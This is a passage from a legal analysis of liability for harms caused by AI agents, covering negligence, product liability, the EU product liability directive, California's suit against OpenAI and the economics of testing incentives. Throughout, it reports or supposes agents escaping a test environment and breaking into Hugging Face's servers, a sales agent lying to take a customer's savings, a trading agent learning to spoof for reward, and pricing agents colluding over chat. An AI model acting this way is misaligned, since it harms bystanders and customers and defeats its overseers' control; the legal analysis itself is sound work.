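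Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In a 1998 case about a drug overdose, the federal appeals judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Under this rule, a jury could hear the claim over the quick test. The developer might then pay for some fires that the test would not have prevented, but it could have avoided that risk by spending $500,000.

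Courts have gone further where the missing precaution would also have provided evidence of what happened. A father and son drowned in a California motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. In 1970 the state's Supreme Court required the motel to prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them. A developer that failed to monitor its agents or keep logs is in much the same position as the motel. Abungu relies on the case to argue that defendants should bear the consequences when their own conduct makes a claim hard to prove.

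A claimant must also show that somebody would have acted on the test result. OpenAI could argue that an alert from the unused monitoring software might have made no difference, since its staff had let the run continue after the June alert. That argument would be risky because letting the run continue after an alert is a worse failure than leaving the software unused.

### Dividing care between developer, deployer and user

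An AI agent often involves several companies. One trains a model, another adapts it, and a third offers it to customers. Ayres and Balkin would make each company's duty depend on its role, as the law does for companies that make and assemble the parts of a product.

In Abungu's example, a hospital's agent schedules operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer could have tested how the agent handles emergencies and warned hospitals about its limits. The hospital could have tried the agent on past cases and had a doctor approve any delay to urgent surgery. A clerk who told the agent to fill every gap in the schedule may also have been careless. More than one of them can be liable, and most American courts would then divide the fault by percentage.

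These shares of responsibility should change as the technology improves. Ayres and Balkin expect users to check the factual claims of a model that often makes things up, but think users could reasonably rely on one that rarely does. If the hospital's doctors have approved 10,000 of the agent's decisions without finding an error, it becomes less careless to stop checking each one, and more of the responsibility should fall on the developer who knows how the agent behaves in unusual cases.

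English law divides responsibility in a similar way. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a non-binding statement on how English law applies to harm caused by AI. In the January draft, the taskforce took the view that AI has no legal personality, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer can be for an employee. Claimants would instead have to show that someone who built, supplied or used the system was at fault, or rely on another established ground such as a contract.

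### Losses that negligence law does not cover

Suppose a developer carelessly releases a sales agent, and the agent lies to a customer and takes her savings. Even if she can prove carelessness and causation, she usually can't recover from the developer under American negligence law. The law protects people from physical injury and property damage, but it covers purely financial loss only in special cases, such as when the defendant had a contract with the claimant or invited her to rely on its advice.

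In a 1931 New York case, a lender lost money after relying on company accounts that accountants had carelessly approved. The court refused to hold the accountants liable, partly because careless words can reach an unlimited number of people. Ramakrishnan imagines a stock trader whose parrot escapes and repeats what sound like market tips. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice has no claim against the owner. The existing rule treats the developer of an agent that defrauds a customer like the parrot's owner, though most people would see a great difference between the parrot and the agent.

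There are similar gaps for other injuries. If a shop's AI security agent locks the doors on an innocent customer, the law generally gives her a remedy only if someone confined her deliberately. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot draws them into sexual conversation will often have no negligence claim, because courts recognise a duty not to cause distress only in narrow circumstances.

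In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, which resembles the Hugging Face case, an agent repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, but the company spends heavily on investigating and protecting itself. He concludes that tort law currently offers no remedy. He cites a 2003 ruling by California's Supreme Court, which held that a former Intel employee was not liable for sending mass emails to its staff because the emails had not damaged or impaired Intel's computers. Hugging Face has a stronger claim than Intel did, since it had to rebuild servers, but a court could still treat the bill for forensic specialists as a purely financial loss.

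### Borrowing the definition of fraud

Ramakrishnan's first proposed fix is a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did it. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing financial loss through fraud because it would be too broad. Under it, a programming teacher could face a lawsuit whenever a former pupil used programming skills to steal.

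He gives several reasons for the narrower duty. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. A customer who reasonably trusts an agent depends on its developer's care. Above all, a developer has made the agent and its tendencies, whereas an employer only hires a person. In a comparable case in 2023, New York's highest court let victims sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded them, although they had lost only money. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known that the employee was likely to commit fraud.

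Under this duty, intent-based law defines the forbidden conduct, but the developer's liability depends on how carefully it designed and tested the agent. In the sales agent case, a court would first compare the agent's behaviour with the elements of fraud: a false statement, made knowingly or with indifference to the truth, to get someone to rely on it, and a loss when they reasonably do. It would then ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent such behaviour, without requiring proof that the developer meant to deceive.

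The court still has to consider intent, but now it is the agent's intent. Suppose the agent told the customer that a boiler had a ten-year guarantee when the guarantee lasted two years. If the agent had just read the correct figure and gave the false one to close the sale, a human who did the same would be committing fraud. If it only produced the wrong number, a human in its place would have made an honest mistake, and the customer would again have an unprotected financial loss. Logs and repeated trials could help the court tell the difference, so this is easier than proving what hundreds of employees at a developer were thinking. Ramakrishnan also suggests a version in which the court would not consider intent and would ask whether the agent broke a clear expectation of safety held by customers or third parties.

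The duty would also have the same limits as the law it borrows from. If two shops' pricing agents learned, without communicating, to keep prices high, their developers would not be liable, because human managers may lawfully do the same. If the agents instead agreed on a price over a chat channel, which would be a crime for humans, their developers could be liable for careless testing, even though no human had agreed to anything.

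### When a malfunction is evidence of carelessness

The second repair would make carelessness easier to prove. In negligence law, some accidents are themselves evidence of carelessness. If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the victim does not have to find out who let go of it. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, if an AI model clearly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, the claimant could take the case to a jury with no other evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could still decline to infer carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

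This would help the defrauded customer only if the first repair were also made, because evidence of carelessness is useless against a defendant who owed her no duty. It would make cases cheaper to bring where a duty exists, and it would help claimants who cannot find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and need the developers' permission to examine new models.

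He considers the objection that claimants would have less reason to uncover evidence of what went wrong inside a company, which can warn the public and prompt regulation. He answers that it would be unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others, and that claimants would still want to prove serious misconduct because it can increase their damages.

A harder problem is whether a malfunction suggests carelessness, which depends on how often careless and careful developers' agents malfunction and how many tasks each group handles. Suppose that careless developers' agents commit ten frauds in every ten million tasks, careful developers' agents commit one, and each group handles half of all tasks. About 91% of frauds would then come from careless developers, so it would be sound to infer carelessness from a fraud. If careless developers handled only a tenth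 of the tasks, their share of frauds would fall to 53%. If, with that same split, careful developers' agents committed five frauds per ten million tasks, it would fall to 18%, and a jury that inferred carelessness from the fraud alone would usually be wrong.

Ramakrishnan assumes that egregious behaviour is strong evidence of negligence. That is plausible for a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide, since basic testing should reveal such a tendency, but less certain for an agent that does something terrible once in a billion tasks. OpenAI's remark about every major lab could help the company here, because if careful labs also lose control of their agents, an escape by itself is weak evidence of carelessness. The stronger version of the rule would be fairer to careful developers if they could rebut the inference of negligence with good records of their testing.

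### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, so the case does not have to satisfy these negligence rules. Both laws let the state act for the public without proving that a particular victim suffered a kind of loss that negligence law recognizes.

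A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. A court can order whoever is responsible to end it, which lawyers call abatement. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the Attorney General cites intrusions into code databases, information websites and foreign government databases of health information. OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

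That number is the most striking allegation in the case, but its value as evidence depends on when the incidents happened. Incidents before July would show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, while later ones would show that the danger continues and so better support an order to end it. The state also needs to show that the incidents were serious enough to threaten the public, since losing control of an agent could mean anything from a blocked request to a break-in. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

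Knowledge can matter in nuisance cases as well. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. The state similarly alleges here that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, and deliberately removed their protections during experiments. OpenAI can answer that it believed the isolated environment would contain the models.

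The complaint also uses the language of negligence, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and saying that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. That last phrase could describe either recklessness or carelessness. A private claimant seeking punitive damages would have to prove which it was, but the state may be able to get an order requiring safer testing in either case.

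The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies. "Fraudulent" has a much broader meaning here than in securities law. The state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, not that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive. Intent matters later, when a judge setting the civil penalty must consider how wilful the misconduct was.

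The lawsuit would not compensate Hugging Face, which would still have to bring its own claim for its $100 million. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, also wants a court order to prevent further attacks. But the nonprofit has to prove knowing access, so it could lose on facts that would let the state win.

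## Product liability for a defective design

Under product liability law, someone hurt by a defective product can sue the businesses that sold it, from the manufacturer to the shop, even without having dealt with them. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect affects the whole product line. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. As in negligence, the claimant must usually have suffered physical injury or property damage, so the customer who lost her savings to a lying sales agent would have no claim either.

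### Risk against utility, and what consumers expect

Under the risk-utility test in the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) likens this test to Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Under either test, a manufacturer that made sensible trade-offs between cost and safety will usually win. The overlap with negligence is so large that a California appeals court ruled in 1998 that a jury could not find a car's design free of defects and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently.

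California's version is easier on claimants. According to the standard jury instruction quoted by Ramakrishnan, once the claimant proves that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the defendant loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury weighs factors including the feasibility and cost of a safer design.

Under the other test, based on consumer expectations, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. This test is stricter because the claimant does not have to propose a better design, and the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care. Some states use only one of the tests and others use both. California allows the consumer test only where people know from everyday experience how safe the product should be.

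Judging a design by consumer expectations can also work against bystanders. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued the maker of fertiliser that the bombers had allegedly turned into explosive. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan objects that the expectations that mattered were those of the people the fertiliser injured. Many victims of AI agents will also be bystanders who never chose to use the agent.

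### Redesigning the agent that lit the stove

Abungu's household agent, which switches on the stove while the resident sleeps, would probably fail the consumer test, because people know without an expert's help that a household assistant should not do that. The developer might argue that it had warned buyers about unexpected behaviour, and Herbosch notes that warnings can lower consumers' expectations. But a neighbour whose flat burned down would not have seen the warning. The test would be much less useful for the hospital's scheduling agent, since few patients know how safely such a system ranks operations.

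Under the risk-utility test, the resident must identify a better design. Suppose the developer sells the agent to a million homes and can foresee that it will cause 20 fires costing $2 million each. An engineer might suggest four changes.

| Alternative design | Cost to build | Value lost to users | Fires prevented | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on when to cook | $6 million | None | 10 | $20 million | $14 million |
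| No permission to use the stove | None | $60 million | 20 | $40 million | −$20 million |
| Resident must approve each use of the stove | $1 million | $8 million | 18 | $36 million | $27 million |
| Monitor that cuts the power if the kitchen is empty | $15 million | None | 15 | $30 million | $15 million |

On these figures, removing the stove from the agent's control is not a reasonable alternative, because users would lose more than they gained. Herbosch similarly argues that a simpler product may not count as a reasonable alternative to an AI product if it lacks the advantages that made people want the AI.

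The resident's best choice is to base the claim on the missing approval step. That step has the largest net benefit and makes causation easy to prove, because a sleeping person would not have approved anything. Further training would have prevented only half the fires, so the resident could not show that it would probably have prevented this one. Relying on the approval step also avoids any argument about what a skipped test would have found.

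The developer can reply that people stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Herbosch describes this "alert fatigue" among people who often have to override a system's warnings. If the agent also asked before dimming the lights or playing music, the resident might approve everything without reading it, and the approval step would prevent far fewer than 18 fires. The alternative design is therefore persuasive only if the agent asks rarely, and only about actions that could hurt someone.

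Product liability also covers only some kinds of monitoring. A program that cuts the power to the stove is part of the product, but a team of employees who watch for misuse is not, so a claim that the developer hired too few of them belongs under negligence law. Ramakrishnan adds that even an automated monitor may not count as part of the product if it runs separately and checks all of a developer's models without sending anything back to them. It would be strange for liability to depend on how the developer connected its software. A court applying negligence law could consider the model, the monitor and the staff together.

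### Whether anyone designs what a model learns

The developer chose to let the agent control the stove, so that permission is a design choice. The agent's tendency to cook at three in the morning is harder to classify. Training adjusts a model's weights by automated trial and error, and Ramakrishnan describes them as "discovered rather than designed". He accepts that a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, can be part of the design. But if the instructions were faultless and the developer failed to test for a hidden tendency, he thinks that asking jurors about an "alternative design" would confuse them, because the issue would be how much testing the developer should have done.

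National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative AI system makes the choices it does. The article suggests that the usual arguments about feasible alternatives may not fit such systems, because no programmer wrote the particular output.

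The law professor Catherine Sharkey disagrees, arguing that a claimant can rely on the choices developers do make, such as how they clean the training data, set up the training and test the result. Ramakrishnan concedes this but worries that a jury told to look at the finished product will misjudge how much those choices matter.

His objection seems stronger for chatbots than for agents. When a chatbot gives harmful advice, the harm comes directly from what the model learned to say. An agent can start a fire only through a tool that somebody connected to it, and the claimant can criticise the decision to connect that tool without explaining why the model misused it.

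### Bad training data as a manufacturing defect

Herbosch would avoid some of these arguments by treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants because liability for manufacturing defects is strict. The seller is liable "even though all possible care was exercised", and the claimant does not have to propose an alternative design.

Herbosch's argument depends on what counts as the product. If the product includes the model and the whole training process, the data is part of the design. If it is only the finished set of parameters and operations that turn an input into an output, the data looks more like a raw material used in manufacturing, and flawed data would resemble bad steel in a car. Herbosch thinks the better interpretation may vary with the circumstances, including whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training, and he acknowledges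 that no established case law supports the idea.

It works well for some mistakes. Suppose the household agent learned from recordings of family life, and a clerical error shifted the times by five hours, so families seemed to cook breakfast at three in the morning. The developer meant to use the correct times, so the agent departs from its intended design. But suppose the times were right and the developer had recorded mostly bakers, who get up at three. The developer then got the data it had planned to use, and the mistake was in the plan.

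Other faults do not come from bad data. Byrd's trading agent, for example, learned to spoof because spoofing earned the highest reward. Herbosch suggests that courts might treat inadequate training in general as a manufacturing defect, which could cover that case too, but then hardly any learned fault would remain a design defect. He openly favours a stricter rule, under which developers would generally pay for the harm their agents do, except where a deployer made an informed and voluntary choice or where much of the AI's benefit goes to other people. That is an argument for strict liability, and it would be clearer for a legislature to adopt it openly than for courts to reach it by classifying data faults as manufacturing defects.

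### Garcia v. Character Technologies

These tests apply only if the AI is a product, and American courts disagree about whether software is one. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product. A California trial court decided in 2023 that social media platforms are not, though it let negligence claims continue.

The first major ruling on a chatbot came in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app. Megan Garcia sued the company after her son Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 following months of conversations with the app's characters. The company argued that the chatbot was a service and that users had a free-speech right to receive its output.

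In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). The alleged defects included the failure to check users' ages. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

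The distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to an age check but much harder to apply to a chatbot that flatters its users and agrees with their delusions, because that flaw appears only in its output. Lighting a stove or deleting a hospital's records expresses nothing, so the developer of an agent that did either would have a weaker free-speech defence than Character Technologies had.

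In January 2026, Garcia settled with Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, so the case never produced a final answer. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the San Francisco cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the 16-year-old's death. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* brings claims in strict liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn, along with an unfair competition claim and two claims arising from his death. His parents allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they rely on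 the consumer test, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

*OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (Malik, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, and argues that Raine misused ChatGPT and that the company's liability is limited. OpenAI also says that Raine had a mental illness before he used ChatGPT. In the wider litigation, the company calls ChatGPT a "software-based service".

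Misuse is a weak defence if the developer could have foreseen it, and a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be teenagers in distress. The argument about his earlier illness may be stronger because it concerns causation. If the jury thinks he might have died anyway, his parents will have to show that the design was still a substantial factor.

In February 2026 a California judge ordered that twelve ChatGPT cases, including Raine's, be coordinated in San Francisco. The lawyers' request described eight cases, five of which involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The claimants mainly allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was defective. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50,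 according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). On 1 December The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated cases at 33. No jury has yet decided whether ChatGPT is defective.

The families could win even if the judge agrees that ChatGPT is a service. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms and awarded a young user $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026). That trial was part of the same litigation in which the court had refused to treat social media platforms as products.

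Other cases involve people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Her death led to a state case and his to a federal one, which a judge refused to pause in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both cases include strict liability claims, but the consumer test fits his better because he was the consumer. OpenAI also faces suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court judging the design would have to ask more generally whether OpenAI could foresee that some users would plan violence and could have built ChatGPT to respond better.

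### The European Union's new directive

The EU has settled by statute much of what American judges are still deciding. Directive 2024/2853 defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and its preamble includes AI systems in that definition. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive. The new rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

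A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test resembles the American consumer test, but it refers to the expectations of the public in general, so bystanders have a stronger position. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A European developer would therefore gain little by arguing that it had not designed the behaviour its model learned.

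The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier to establish. If the resident whose agent lit the stove presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Lighting the stove to cook while the household slept would probably count as such a malfunction.

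Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If a case is so technically complex that the claimant would face excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that it is likely, and the court will presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

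A developer's main defence is the state-of-the-art defence. A developer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, at the time of release or while it still controlled the product, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so the ignorance of the developer's own staff is no excuse. The defence should fail if another laboratory had published a test that would have revealed the fault, but it could succeed for a tendency that no existing evaluation or interpretability method could detect. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile that possibility with the preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour. Member states may remove the defence for certain kinds of product.

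Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It excludes property and data used only for work, and purely financial loss. A company in Hugging Face's position would receive no compensation.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing under national negligence rules, including for losses the product directive doesn't cover. If a claimant proved that a developer or deployer had been careless in certain ways, the court could have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Herbosch still thinks shifting the burden of proof in this way would help, partly because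 it would give companies a reason to keep careful logs.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would settle the US debate over whether AI is a product by classifying AI systems as products. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it.

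The bill would stop OpenAI from relying on the word "service", but courts would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable alternative to a learned behaviour, which is harder. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and it has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Harm before anything is sold

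American product liability applies to products that a business sells or otherwise distributes. OpenAI had not sold or distributed the agents it was testing in July, so Hugging Face would probably have no product claim, however badly OpenAI had designed them. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap when thieves steal a model from its developer, or when a developer lends one to a trusted outside tester whose staff misuse it. He imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model to sell its other chatbots online. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother could sue in negligence, but he could not bring a product claim because nobody sold or distributed the model.

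Courts could define distribution broadly enough to cover these cases, but Ramakrishnan warns that doing so would also expose the wrong people to liability. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects. If a company distributes a model by releasing it free and non-commercially, then a hobbyist who puts that model in an app and shares it might be distributing it too.

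European law may reach slightly further because it also covers products that a business puts into service without selling them, which means using them commercially in the EU for the first time. That might include the sales model if the developer used it there, but is less likely to include a capability test in a closed environment.

Public authorities can sue under other laws. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over its collection of children's data and its claims that ChatGPT was safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. An internal incident can also matter in a later product case. If OpenAI sold an agent built on the same model, and that agent broke out of its limits and damaged a customer's property, the July break-in would be strong evidence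 that the company could have foreseen the risk.

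## How each rule changes the reward for testing and interpretability

A developer that studies its own agents may find flaws it can fix, but it also creates records that claimants can use to show what it knew. Rane calls it a paradox that the people best able to foresee an AI system's harmful behaviour have the least incentive to look for it. The strength of that disincentive depends on the liability rule, and economists worked out much of how it does so in the 1990s.

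### Shavell's model of information about risk

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) considers a business that does not know whether its activity is dangerous. Before deciding what precautions to take, the business can pay a fixed price to find out, for instance by running more laboratory tests. It cares only about its average costs, so it treats a certain loss of $10 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million as equally bad. The paper also assumes that the business has no insurance and that courts never make mistakes.

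Under strict liability, this business does what is best for society, because it pays for the test, any precautions and any harm, and nobody else in the model bears a cost. Suppose a test costs T, the chance of a flaw is p, the flaw would cause harm H, and removing it costs F, which is less than H. Testing costs T + pF on average, because the business pays for the fix only if it finds the flaw. Without a test, it can release the product and pay pH on average, or apply the fix just in case and pay F. It will test whenever T + pF is less than both pH and F.

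Under negligence, the reward for testing depends on whether failing to investigate counts as fault. *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) describes a "complete" rule, which makes a business liable if it fails to gather information that was worth its cost, even if it sensibly used the information it had. That rule gives the right incentive, as does one that requires the precautions that would have been reasonable if the business had gathered that information.

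A court could instead judge the precautions only by what the business actually knew. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this the "actual information" rule in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. It can discourage testing, because a business has to take fewer precautions if it knows less about the risks.

### A test that society would want

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw. If nobody fixes the flaw, it will cause $100 million of harm. A test that always finds it costs $1 million, and fixing it completely costs $20 million. Testing the agent and fixing any flaw therefore costs $3 million on average, which is $1 million for the test plus a 10% chance of paying $20 million. Releasing the agent untested causes $10 million of harm on average, so testing and fixing saves society $7 million on average.

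The developer compares its own costs, which depend on the rule.

| Rule | Cost of testing ($ million) | Cost of not testing ($ million) | Developer's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability requires actual knowledge of the flaw | 3 | 0 | Not testing |
| Strict liability, and victims can always prove causation | 3 | 10 | Testing |
| Strict liability, and victims can prove causation one time in five | 3 | 2 | Not testing |
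| Negligence, and skipping the test is careless | 3 | 10 | Testing |
| Negligence, and skipping the test is not careless | 3 | 0 | Not testing |

A rule that requires actual knowledge works well once a developer has found the flaw, because the fix costs $20 million and the damages would cost $100 million. But the rule gives the developer no reason to look for flaws. Securities fraud law does somewhat better where recklessness is enough for liability, because a firm that suspects its trading agent is spoofing takes a legal risk by not checking. Price-fixing law gives managers no legal reason to test, because a manager who discovers that a shop's agent has learned to keep prices high is no more liable than one who never looked.

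The zero in the last row comes from the actual information rule. Before testing, the developer faces an average loss of $10 million, so spending $20 million to prevent it would be wasteful. A court that considers only the fix will therefore conclude that releasing the agent without it was reasonable. A court that also considers the test should conclude the opposite, because $3 million of testing and repairs would have prevented $10 million of harm.

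If victims can always prove causation, testing costs the developer less than skipping it whenever the developer sees more than a 30% chance that a court would call skipping the test careless. A negligence rule can therefore encourage testing even while the law is unsettled, as long as claimants have a fair chance of winning.

### When victims cannot prove the cause

Strict liability fails in the third row because most victims cannot prove that the agent harmed them. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) points out that liability gives too little incentive to reduce risk if injurers might escape being sued or be unable to pay in full. In this example, testing is worthwhile for the developer only if victims can prove causation more than 30% of the time. If the developer already knew about the flaw, it would fix it above 20%, because the fix would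 cost less than the expected damages. Between 20% and 30%, it would therefore fix a known flaw but would not pay to look for one.

Negligence has the same weakness, because victims must prove causation there too. But Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives developers a stronger reason to avoid producing evidence of causation. If victims prove that a careful developer's model hurt them, the developer must pay under strict liability but not under negligence.

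His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which would let anyone run the model privately. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs can help show whether a hacker used it, but if it publishes the weights, victims may never find out which model the hacker used.

Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping the model on the developer's servers leads to $10 million of harm on average, all of which victims can trace to the developer. Publishing the weights leads to $30 million of harm on average, but victims can trace only a fifth of it. A strictly liable developer would pay $10 million if it kept the model and $6 million if it published the weights, so it would have a reason to choose the more harmful option. Under negligence, it would pay nothing if it kept the model and ran it carefully, but could pay $6 million if it published the weights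 without a good reason.

The argument is sound for developers that expect a court to find them careful, but a developer that expects to be found careless has the same reason under both rules to avoid leaving evidence. The comparison also depends on courts being willing to treat publishing a model's weights as careless. They may not be, since published weights help independent researchers and people defending their own systems. Strict liability would do better in the comparison if courts presumed causation against a developer that had failed to keep logs, as California's Supreme Court did against the motel without a lifeguard.

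### Punitive damages and flaws that remain

The example so far has assumed that the fix removes all the harm, but AI developers can often only make bad behaviour rarer. Suppose the $20 million fix leaves $30 million of harm, and withdrawing the agent would cost the developer more than releasing it. The developer will then release the agent whatever the test shows.

Under strict liability with ordinary compensation, testing now costs the developer $6 million on average. The test costs $1 million, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the developer also pays $20 million for the fix and $30 million in damages. Not testing still costs $10 million, so the developer tests.

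If juries triple the damages whenever the developer knew about the flaw, the remaining $30 million of harm costs the developer $90 million, which raises the average cost of testing to $12 million. Not testing costs $10 million, because a developer that did not know about the flaw pays only ordinary compensation. The developer will therefore skip a test that would save society $4 million on average.

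Tripling damages for every known flaw is harsher than current law, since a jury might well decide that a developer that spent $20 million on a fix had not consciously disregarded the risk. In the example, the developer would skip the test only if it thought the chance of triple damages was above two in three. But Ramakrishnan adds that evidence of wrongdoing also tends to increase what juries award for pain and suffering. That would be true under strict liability too, so test results could still hurt the developer if strict liability replaced negligence.

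Punitive damages can also encourage testing if juries award them for deliberate ignorance. If a developer that skipped the test faced more than a one-in-ten chance of triple damages, testing would again be cheaper, even if developers that knew of a flaw always paid triple. But as with wilful blindness, a developer that had never thought of the test would be unlikely to face such an award.

A partial fix also changes the incentive to test under negligence. A developer that tests and applies the fix has been careful, so it pays $3 million on average and the victims bear the remaining harm. Testing saves the developer $7 million, compared with $4 million under strict liability. Negligence can therefore encourage too much testing. Louis Kaplow and Shavell found the same result in 1992 for businesses seeking legal advice about the harm they might cause.

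In the example, a test is worth at most $5 million to society. If courts required precautions that suited the real danger, whether or not that danger had been worth discovering, a developer would pay up to $8 million for the test. The $8 million figure assumes that a careless developer pays for all $100 million of harm. If the developer paid only for the $70 million that the fix would have prevented, it would spend no more than $5 million on the test. Excessive testing also seems a minor worry for AI, since other developers can learn from a published result.

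### Testing a hiring agent for unequal results

The same figures can describe discrimination. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hiring agent produces an unequal result that the employer could not justify, costing rejected women $100 million in lost pay. A bias test costs $1 million, and switching to a version without the problem costs $20 million. Disparate impact liability does not depend on what the employer knew or include punitive damages, so the employer gains nothing by staying ignorant. If the women can prove their case, the employer's expected cost is $10 million without testing and $3 million with it.

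To prove their case, the rejected women need the selection rates for men and women, which applicants rarely have. If they could prove it only one time in five, not testing would cost the employer $2 million on average, and the employer would skip the test. This problem is worse with bias tests than in other fields because the test results are the evidence the women lack.

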